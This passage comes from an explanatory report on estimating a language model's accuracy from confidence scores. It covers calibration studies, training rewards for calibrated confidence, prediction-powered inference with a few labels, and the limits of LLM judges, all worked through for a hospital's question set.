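| Mean gap | −3 | +11 | +39 |

The three points lie on a straight line with a slope of 18/60 = 0.3:

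conf(D) = 63.5 + 0.3 · A(D)

The model's confidence behaves as if it started at a default of about 91% and moved only 30% of the way to the true accuracy. It falls by 18 points from the easy dataset to the hard one. The simple difference of confidences method subtracts this drop from the 95% accuracy on the easy dataset, so it would predict 77% accuracy on the hard dataset, where the actual accuracy is 35%.

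Solving the equation for accuracy gives the right answer on all three datasets. A new dataset will rarely lie exactly on the line, though. If its average confidence is e points above the line, the estimate is

Â(D) = (conf(D) − 63.5) / 0.3 = A(D) + e / 0.3

so a 3-point wobble in confidence becomes a 10-point error in estimated accuracy.

With 5,000 questions, chance would cause little of this variation. If single scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of 0.2 points, which adds 0.7 points to the error in predicted accuracy. The prompt can matter much more. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that three models stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, although their accuracy was similar. This is another reason to use the same prompt for the labelled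 datasets and the hospital's questions.

Fitting accuracy directly as a function of confidence, as Guillory and colleagues did with differences in accuracy and confidence between datasets, reduces the error by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average accuracy of the labelled datasets. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points across datasets, and confidence rises by 0.3 points for each point of accuracy, typically deviating from that line by 3 points. The typical error is then 9.3 points, compared with 10 from fitting confidence as a function of accuracy and inverting the line. If the typical deviation is 7.5 points, the direct fit has an error of 18 points and the inverted fit 25, the same as guessing the average accuracy every time.

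Real slopes can be even lower. Seven of the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested scored below 50% on the logic puzzles and much higher on SciQ, SAT-EN and BoolQ. Straight lines through each model's four results have slopes between 0.02 and 0.31.

For some of these models, no line can predict accuracy well from average confidence. Claude Haiku 3 had almost the same average confidence on the logic puzzles (67.4%) and reading comprehension (67.5%), but its accuracy was 29% on the first and 88% on the second. Any reasonable estimate from average confidence alone would be about 30 points off on at least one of them. GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles (86%) than on reading comprehension (79%), but it answered 36% of the logic puzzles correctly and 93% of the reading comprehension questions. A line that predicts higher accuracy from higher confidence would rank the two datasets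 in the wrong order.

A fitted line is more likely to predict accuracy well when the datasets share a format and subject and differ mainly in difficulty. Within LifeEval, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The hospital would probably get better predictions by fitting the line to labelled sets of earlier staff questions than to a mixture of public exams.

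The line relating accuracy to confidence also differs between models. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on newly generated yes-or-no reasoning problems. The models had nearly the same average confidence but very different accuracy, so the average amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy ranged from about 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. For every 10-point fall in confidence, accuracy fell by about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, about 15 for Llama 3.1, and about 5 for people who answered the same kind of question.

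Newer models do not share a line either. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported an ECE of 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, worse than the 0.188 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and was underconfident on all four types of question. A hospital that corrected one of these models with a line fitted on another could make its accuracy estimate worse.

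### Ratings of effort and ability

Other self-assessments might respond better to difficulty than confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 38 tasks and then rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence, their ability to solve the task, the effort they had spent, and four other qualities. The tasks were either standard ones from an older benchmark, BIG-Bench, or hard ones from newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and reversed the effort ratings, so that low effort counts as a prediction of success.

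| Rating | Mean gap, standard tasks | Mean gap, hard tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +20 | +42 | 22 |
| Ability | +14 | +39 | 25 |
| Effort | 0 | +13 | 13 |

The figures are averages over the 12 models, in percentage points. Effort had the smallest gap on hard tasks, and its gap changed least between standard and hard tasks. Someone who used standard tasks to correct the effort ratings would still overestimate accuracy on hard tasks by 13 points on average. The average gap of zero on standard tasks also combines large errors in both directions, from −19 points for one model to +15 for another.

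Rescaling sets each model's lowest rating to 0 and its highest to 1, so a rescaled rating depends on the model's other ratings and is not a probability. If a model's ratings run from 5 to 10, a rating of 8 becomes 0.60. If the model also gives even one rating of 1 elsewhere, the same 8 becomes 0.78. A user would have to fit the relation between effort and accuracy on labelled data instead of reading the average rating as a percentage.

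Some evidence suggests that effort ratings reflect the model's own difficulty with a task. Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, whereas confidence changed less consistently with size. Effort was usually the best predictor of failure on reasoning tasks, while confidence or ability more often did best on factual recall tasks. The hospital's questions probably include both kinds, so a rating fitted on one kind might not suit the other.

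### Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

Few studies compare different types of confidence score on the same datasets. Xu and colleagues come closest, using nine sets of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the average ECE over the nine sets, in percentage points. Each figure is an upper limit on the average error of the accuracy estimate.

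| Score | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Probabilities stated for several guesses | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Agreement and stated confidence, three samples | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Probability of the first token | 16.7 | – | – |
| Forecast of the total score, after answering | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Forecast of the total score, before answering | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

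(These averages come from the results for the nine sets. The published column of averages swaps Claude and GPT-4o, so forecasting first reduced GPT-4o's error by 43%, not by 58% as Xu and colleagues state.)

Llama's token probabilities fell more than its stated confidence when the questions were harder. Its accuracy was nearly 60 points lower on expert chemistry than on high-school biology. Given the published accuracies and expected calibration errors, its average token probability must have fallen by at least 24 points. Its stated confidence probably fell by only 7 to 11 points, assuming the model was overconfident throughout the chemistry set.

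The poor result for three samples is only weak evidence against using agreement between samples to measure confidence. The score combined agreement with the model's stated confidence, and the paper reports a temperature of 0 for its experiments. If that setting also applied to the repeated samples, they would have been almost identical however difficult the task was.

Michael and colleagues found a different order for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than token probability on most question sets, and token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. The difference may arise because their models explained an answer before giving it. Once the explanation has named option C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, so the token probability measures how consistent the answer is with the explanation, not how likely the explanation is to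 be right.

How closely token probability agrees with confidence expressed in words can also vary between tasks. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the association between them on eight tasks. The association was stronger on easier tasks for 20 of 29 models, but the overall trend was too uncertain to establish its direction. Agreement between the two scores does not prove that either is right. On one task, built from humorous edits of names, they agreed closely but accuracy was low, perhaps because both depended on how familiar the names looked.

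A model's confidence scores are also inconsistent when it judges each option of a four-option question separately. Exactly one option is correct, so the scores should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average total was between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when it presented each option as the user's. The totals exceeded 100% whether confidence was measured by token probabilities, stated percentages or words. Options presented as the model's own answer therefore received an average confidence of 50% to 79%, although only 25% of them were correct.

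### Instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The second stage often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 became the standard evidence that this stage harms calibration, because the model's token probabilities were well calibrated before it but not after.

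*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four newer model families. The post-trained models were consistently overconfident on the exam questions of MMLU. Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, for example, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.7% over the 57 subjects.

Luo and colleagues use the base model to correct the finished model's confidence without any labels. Both models answer the same questions, and the user chooses a temperature that brings the finished model's option probabilities close to the base model's. If the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence is little help in judging the finished model's answer. When the base model gives the finished model's answer less than an equal share of the probability, the best match for that question is an infinite temperature,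 which makes all options equally likely. They therefore use only the questions on which the models agree.

This reduced Gemma's ECE to 8.6%, slightly below the 9.8% from temperature scaling with labels. The base model need not be related to the model being calibrated. With Gemma's base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions of MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 7.0%, so its average confidence would be within 7 points of its accuracy. The method would suit the hospital if the hospital could obtain option probabilities, but it relies on the base model being calibrated on the hospital's questions. Base models also had the hidden regions of miscalibration that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found.

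Reasoning before the answer makes token probabilities less responsive to difficulty. In *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), seven models answered questions in 57 subjects either directly or after reasoning. Reasoning raised their confidence, and it did so more when the answer was wrong. If it adds u points to the confidence of correct answers and v points to that of wrong ones, average confidence on a dataset with accuracy A rises by

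u · A + v · (1 − A)

With u = 5 and v = 15, average confidence rises by 6 points when accuracy is 90% and by 12 points when it is 30%. Confidence therefore rises most where the model was already likely to be overconfident. This calculation leaves out any gain in accuracy from the reasoning.

Stated confidence doesn't have to follow the same pattern, and on LifeEval it responded much more to task difficulty in reasoning models than in other models. Having the same model reason more has a smaller effect. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, standard and high reasoning effort and measured expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076, which differ by no more than the variation between runs.

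#### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The reward used in training can matter more than the amount of reasoning. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with different rewards. One version received a reward only for correct answers. The CALIBER version also stated its confidence twice, before reasoning (p₁) and after answering (p₂), and received the additional reward

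[1 − (p₁ − m)²] + [1 − (p₂ − c)²]

Here m is the share of the model's sampled attempts at the question that were correct, and c is 1 if this attempt was correct and 0 otherwise. A model maximises the expected reward by stating its true probability of success.

The table uses the confidence stated after the answer. Each confidence figure is accuracy plus ECE, the highest average confidence that fits the published results.

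| Dataset | Before this training: accuracy | Confidence, at most | Correctness reward: accuracy | Confidence, at most | CALIBER: accuracy | Confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 75% | 89% | 83% | 99.5% | 82% | 84% |
| GPQA | 54% | 79% | 60% | 99.9% | 58% | 61% |
| TriviaQA | 53% | 82% | 57% | 99.2% | 57% | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 4% | 92% | 5% | 99.3% | 5% | 45% |

The results for the correctness reward are consistent with a model that states about 99% confidence on almost every question. The reward did not depend on the stated confidence. The model's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 on all four datasets, so its scores also contained almost no information about whether a given answer was correct. No correction of such scores could recover a dataset's accuracy.

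CALIBER restored much of the tendency for confidence to fall on harder tasks. On GPQA, whose science questions differ from the training problems, average confidence was within 3 points of accuracy. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, average confidence was still between 35% and 45%, while accuracy was 5%. Accuracy fell by 77 points from mathematics to SimpleQA, while confidence fell by 35 to 49 points.

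Another version, which stated its confidence only before reasoning, is a real example of a constant score. Its ECE on the mathematics problems was 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's 0.022. But the published figures fit an average confidence of about 80% on all four datasets, so its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.756. A developer who checked calibration only on mathematics would not notice the problem. Finlay and colleagues found that confidence can collapse in this way when a model states similar confidence in all its attempts at a question, because the reward then barely differs between them.

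None of these studies measured how training changes the average agreement among a model's sampled answers on easy and hard datasets. Training that concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers would raise agreement even if it did not make the model more accurate.

### Forecasts of the total score

The hospital could also ask the model how many of the questions it expects to answer correctly. If the model were consistent, this number would equal the sum of its confidence scores, so it would provide no information beyond their average. In practice, the two estimates can differ widely.

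Xu and colleagues gave models ten questions at a time. In one version, the model answered the questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it read the questions and forecast its score without answering them, and a separate prompt asked for the answers. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's forecast before answering averaged at most 54%, while the confidence it stated with individual answers was probably about 84%. Accuracy was 38% and 35% under the two procedures.

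In the earlier table, forecasting first gave the lowest average error for all three models. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with the model's estimate of its chances. For Llama and Claude, part of the gain can be explained more simply by generally lower forecasts, which help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Claude answered about 89% of college biology questions correctly, and its ECE on them was 17.1 points for the forecast and 4.2 for ordinary stated confidence. Only GPT-4o's forecasts became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

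In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues compared people with ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models over five studies, with tasks such as predicting Academy Award winners and identifying drawings. Both people and models tended to overestimate their scores, and the models judged their own performance about as accurately as people did. The models did not consistently improve their estimates after the task, although estimating should be easier once a model has seen its own attempts. By contrast, people who forecast 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically say 16 afterwards, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*.

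The models in these experiments are now old, and more recent results, such as those of Yang and colleagues, concern single questions. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. They recognised the hardest problems, but their ratings of the others had little relation to how often they succeeded. If a forecast had the same weakness, the hospital might use it to spot an exceptionally hard set of questions, but two ordinary sets could get almost the same score even if the model's accuracy on them was quite different.

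## What the estimate is worth in labelled examples

An estimate from confidence scores is worth as many labels as it would take to match its error. If the hospital labels n randomly chosen answers, the expected absolute error of the measured accuracy is about

0.8 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

This is the standard error times 0.8, because the average distance from the centre of a bell curve is 0.8 standard deviations. If an unlabelled estimate has a mean absolute error of e, setting the two errors equal and solving for n gives its worth in labels:

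n ≈ 0.64 · p(1 − p) / e²

For a true accuracy of 70% and an error of 6 points, n = 0.64 × 0.21 / 0.0036, or about 37 labels. The table gives the same calculation for other errors:

| Error of the unlabelled estimate | Labels, accuracy 50% | Labels, accuracy 70% | Labels, accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 points | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| 6 points | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| 3 points | 177 | 149 | 64 |
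| 1 point | 1,592 | 1,337 | 573 |

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found median errors of 8 points for ATC and 13 points for the random forest. At 70% accuracy, these estimates would be worth about 21 and 8 labels, respectively. Fu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to get their figure of 40 labels.

Expressing the unlabelled estimate as an equivalent number of labelled examples somewhat overstates its value. The hospital can calculate a standard error for the accuracy it measures on a labelled sample. The unlabelled estimate's 6-point error is an average over other datasets, and the error on the hospital's own questions could be 1 point or 20.

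Collecting more unlabelled questions doesn't improve the confidence-based estimate much, because it reduces chance error but not bias. By contrast, labelling 148 questions instead of 37 halves the error of an accuracy estimate made from the labels.

### Combining confidence with a few labels

The hospital doesn't have to choose between the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small labelled sample to measure how wrong a large set of predictions is, then correct for it. With N unlabelled and n labelled questions, the estimate of accuracy is

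Â = (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − sᵢ)

where j runs over the unlabelled questions and i over the labelled ones. Suppose average confidence is 82% on the unlabelled questions. On 100 labelled ones, it is 80% and accuracy is 69%. The model is 11 points overconfident on the labelled questions, so the estimate is 82 − 11 = 71%. The labels alone would give 69%, but the scores suggest that the sample was slightly harder than the rest.

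This is the same arithmetic as the difference of confidences, with the labelled sample as the source data. (Survey statisticians have long called it the difference estimator.) Because the labelled questions are a random sample of the hospital's own, their mean gap is on average the same as that of the unlabelled ones, and

E[Â] = E[s] + E[c] − E[s] = E[c]

The estimate is therefore unbiased however badly calibrated the scores are, as long as the labelled questions are sampled at random. If the specialists label only the cardiology questions, or the ones they find quickest to answer, the correction measures the gap between confidence and accuracy on those questions instead of the whole dataset. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) warn in *AutoEval Done Right* that the intervals may then no longer be valid.

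The hospital also must not fit the scores on the same labels it uses for the correction. If it fitted a logistic regression on them, for example, cᵢ − sᵢ would average zero on those answers, so the correction would be zero.

#### The variance

The labelled and unlabelled questions are separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(Â) = Var(c − s)/n + Var(s)/N
Var(c − s) = Var(c) + Var(s) − 2·Cov(c, s)

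If the scores are calibrated, a fraction s of the answers with score s are correct, so Cov(c, s) = Var(s) and Var(c − s) = p(1 − p) − Var(s).

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.7, its scores are calibrated with a variance of 0.07, and there are 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled questions. The variance of the combined estimate is (0.21 − 0.07)/100 + 0.07/10,000 = 0.001407, so its standard error is 3.75 points. The 100 labels alone give a standard error of 4.6 points, and matching the combined estimate without the scores would take 0.21/0.001407 ≈ 149 labels. Using the scores narrows the 95% interval from 9.0 points on either side to 7.4. Even with unlimited unlabelled questions, the combined estimate would be only as precise as one from 150 labels alone.

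Useless scores do harm. If they had the same variance but no relation to correctness, Var(c − s) would be 0.28, the standard error would rise to 5.3 points, and the 100 labels would be worth only 75. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight λ:

Â_λ = λ · (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − λsᵢ)

With λ = 0, the scores drop out and only the labels count. With λ = 1, this is the original estimate. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, and the variance is smallest at

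λ* = Cov(c, s) / ( (1 + n/N) · Var(s) )

where it equals

(Var(c)/n) · ( 1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N) )

Here ρ is the correlation between score and correctness. If the scores are uncorrelated with correctness, the best weight λ is zero, so they don't make the estimate worse. When N is much larger than n, the n labels combined with the scores give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would give alone. In practice, the user has to estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds some error.

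The weight λ also makes the scale of the scores irrelevant. Adding 20 points to every score changes nothing, and multiplying every score by 10 only divides λ by 10, so the hospital could even use summed log-probabilities as scores.

The mean gap determines the error when there are no labels. With some labels, the correction removes that gap, and the number of labels the scores save depends on their discrimination. In the invented cases from earlier, the constant score of 0.7 estimated accuracy exactly without labels, but it saves no labels because it has no variance. The perfectly sorted scores, 0.99 for correct answers and 0.90 for wrong ones, gave an estimate 26 points too high without labels. With a weight of 1/0.09, or about 11, they give the accuracy almost exactly, and a handful of labels is enough to find that weight.

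### How many labels the scores can save

Most studies of confidence report AUROC instead of the correlation. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

1/(1 − ρ²) = 1 + d² · p(1 − p)

and each AUROC corresponds to one value of d:

| AUROC | Worth of 100 labels, accuracy 70% | Worth of 100 labels, accuracy 95% |
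|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 103 | 101 |
| 0.7 | 112 | 103 |
| 0.8 | 130 | 107 |
| 0.9 | 169 | 116 |
| 0.95 | 214 | 126 |

The classifiers that Jafar and colleagues tested on unseen medical collections had an AUROC of about 0.63. At 70% accuracy, using such scores alongside 100 labelled examples would help only as much as labelling five more. The savings are even smaller for a very accurate model, because with few wrong answers there is little variation in correctness for the scores to explain.

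Boyeau and colleagues used the method to estimate the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, taking the probability each model gave its chosen label as its confidence score. Averaged over 250 random splits into labelled and unlabelled images, the estimates were about as good as those from 50% more labels alone, as in the worked example. The weighted and unweighted versions did about equally well. In a second test, on predictions of how mutations affect a protein, the weighted version again gained about 50%, but the unweighted version did worse than the labels alone.

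The experiment on language models used 16,000 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o mini as an automatic judge. The gain in estimating the strength of 20 models was 20% to 25% with this judge and 20% to 35% with others.

#### A proven ceiling

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on such gains when the scores come from a judge, a second model that marks each answer as correct or wrong. If the labelled sample is random, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the weighted one above, so the gain is at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). That factor is at most 2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers.

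The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The ceiling applies to any judge that is no more accurate than one that accepts every answer, which would be right a fraction p of the time.

Dorner and colleagues extend the ceiling to graded scores, though only for the weighted estimator. Let r be the recalibrated score, meaning the true share of correct answers among those with the same score. If a judge accepts each answer with probability r, its verdicts are right with probability

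a = E[ r² + (1 − r)² ] = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between r and correctness, which is at least as high as that of the raw score. If a ≤ p, rearranging gives

1/(1 − ρ²) ≤ 2p

So the same condition implies a ceiling slightly below 2. At 70% accuracy, the ceiling is 1.4. The worked example's factor of 1.5 exceeds this because its scores give a = 0.72, just above the model's accuracy.

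A better judge raises the limit, to a factor of 4 if it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. But in the experiments on MMLU's exam questions, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Graded scores from Llama 3.1 405B did better than its yes-or-no verdicts, but the factor was still below 2 when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 and only slightly above 2 when it judged Llama 3 70B.

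These judges are old, and a 2026 judge would save more labels on a 2024 model, but the theorem applies to models from any year. The hospital would presumably want to evaluate one of the best current models, and a much better judge is hard to find for those. None of these experiments used a language model's confidence in its own answers, so the AUROC table is the best available guide to that case.

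Two older studies report much larger savings from methods that risk bias. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) assumes that the scores of positive and negative examples each follow a standard curve. With 20 labels, its method closely estimated the precision and recall of a pedestrian detector, but the estimate was biased for a digit classifier whose scores didn't fit the curves. *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) averages past accuracy by confidence level and reweights old test data to resemble new data. It reports saving 80% to 100% of the labels on small classifiers, under shifts created by changing the mix of two known groups. A saving of 100% means that the old labels were enough, and the hospital can't check that assumption.

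#### Choosing which questions to label

The hospital can also use the scores to choose which answers to label. It could sort its 5,000 answers by confidence, divide them into ten groups of 500, and have specialists label ten random answers from each. The average of those 100 labels is an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Because each group supplies the same number of answers, the sample is less likely to be unusually hard or easy. For calibrated scores with a variance of 0.07, the standard error is again close to 3.75 points, and the hospital doesn't have to fit a weight.

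Sampling from score groups and applying a fixed correction use the same information, so combining them adds little. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, with labels for a quarter of each collection. After sampling from ten score groups, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3% more, making 100 labels as useful as 101 to 106 without the correction.

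Taking more labels from the groups where answers are least predictable sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when answers with confident scores were a mix of right and wrong. A medical dataset full of popular myths could have this problem. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with equal shares from each score group and a plain average.

### Stating a level, ranking datasets and noticing a fall

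How much accuracy the hospital needs from the estimate depends on what it wants to decide.

The hospital can use confidence scores to report that the model is right 70% of the time only if the mean gap between confidence and accuracy on its own questions is zero or known. With a random labelled sample, it doesn't need that assumption. If the hospital only wants to know whether accuracy is above 60%, a rough bound on the gap may be enough. For example, if the model is never more than 20 points overconfident on such questions, average confidence of 90% means that accuracy is at least 70%. Average confidence of 75% would guarantee only 55%, so accuracy could still be below 60%.

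*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, so it isn't valid if the user keeps labelling until the answer is clear. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) develops a test of whether accuracy exceeds a baseline that the user can stop at any time. Unlabelled data improve the test even when there are few of them and the predictions are poor, but the test assumes that correct answers have the same distribution of scores as in the baseline case, and that wrong answers do too. A model that becomes more confident in its mistakes would violate this assumption.

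**Ranking datasets.** For two datasets answered by one model,

conf(1) − conf(2) = [A(1) − A(2)] + [G(1) − G(2)]

Average confidence ranks two datasets correctly by accuracy as long as the difference in their mean gaps (confidence minus accuracy) doesn't outweigh the difference in their accuracy. Within that limit, the gaps can be large and can even grow with difficulty, which brings the confidence averages closer together but keeps them in order. This requirement is much weaker than a gap of zero, but it still failed for GPT-4o, which was more confident on logic puzzles than on reading comprehension, and for some models on chat categories. It is most plausible for datasets with the same format and subject, such as question sets from several departments.

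**Noticing a fall in accuracy over time.** The same equation applies when comparing one month with the next, so the comparison is reliable only if the mean gap stays roughly constant, though the gap need not be zero. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the averages of two sets of 5,000 differ by chance by about half a point, so a 3-point drop in mean confidence is almost certainly real. If confidence responds to difficulty as weakly as in the earlier example, such a drop could mean that accuracy has fallen by 10 points.

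Steady confidence is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. New treatment guidelines can lower accuracy without changing any confidence scores. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, showed this with a small neural network that separates two crescents of points. They rotated the points 2 degrees at a time, which moved each crescent into the area the network assigned to the other. Average confidence, the difference of confidences and ATC all failed to track the decline in accuracy.

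Their own method matches each batch of data to the previous one and carries the original labels forward. The limit on its error grows with every step, so it triggers new labelling when its uncertainty passes a threshold. As a simpler precaution, the hospital could label a random sample each quarter. It would need about 180 labels per quarter for a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% to be twice its standard error, or 120 if using the confidence scores reduced the number by as much as in the worked example.

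### Choosing between models

Comparing models is the hardest of these decisions, because the mean gap between confidence and accuracy varies by model and the differences in accuracy are often small. Sun, Li and colleagues tested five models with similar average confidence but very different accuracies, so a hospital that went by average confidence would have rated them equal. Choosing between prompts is similar, but the differences are even smaller.

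An automatic judge can also rank a worse model above a better one. Dorner and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge answers 84% of the questions correctly, and two better models answer all of those and some others correctly, for accuracies of 88% and 92%. The judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives the first model 96% and the second 92%. The second model scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

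It is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and apply the same correction to every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large judging Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
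| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One correction for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate weighted estimate for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse. It divides by the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. This gap was 38 points for Qwen's answers and only 9 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models. Separate corrections restored the right sign, but the resulting interval still misses the true difference.

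Each model therefore needs labels for its own answers. On multiple-choice questions, one answer key works for every model. Using the same questions for every model also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two models have accuracies of 70% and 75%, and on 15% of the questions exactly one of them is right. About 240 shared questions are enough to make the 5-point difference twice its standard error. With separate samples, the hospital would need about 640 questions for each model. For free-text answers, specialists have to grade each model's responses, so every additional model adds to the labelling work.

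When Liu and colleagues ranked the 19 question-answering systems, methods that estimated each system's accuracy with less error did not necessarily pick the best system more often. Picking the best system depends on the estimated differences in accuracy between systems, and the errors in those differences can be large even when the error for each system is modest.

With many candidates, the hospital can save more of its specialists' time by dropping weak models early. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) does this for benchmarks that already have labels, where the main expense is running the models. The method predicts each model's unseen results from patterns in other models' results, then corrects each model's estimate separately to keep it unbiased. It uses most of its model calls on the models that still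 look best. It needed up to 46% fewer calls than a standard method without predictions to find the best model 95% of the time. The hospital could divide its specialists' time in the same way, having them grade a few answers from every candidate and then mostly answers from the two or three leaders.
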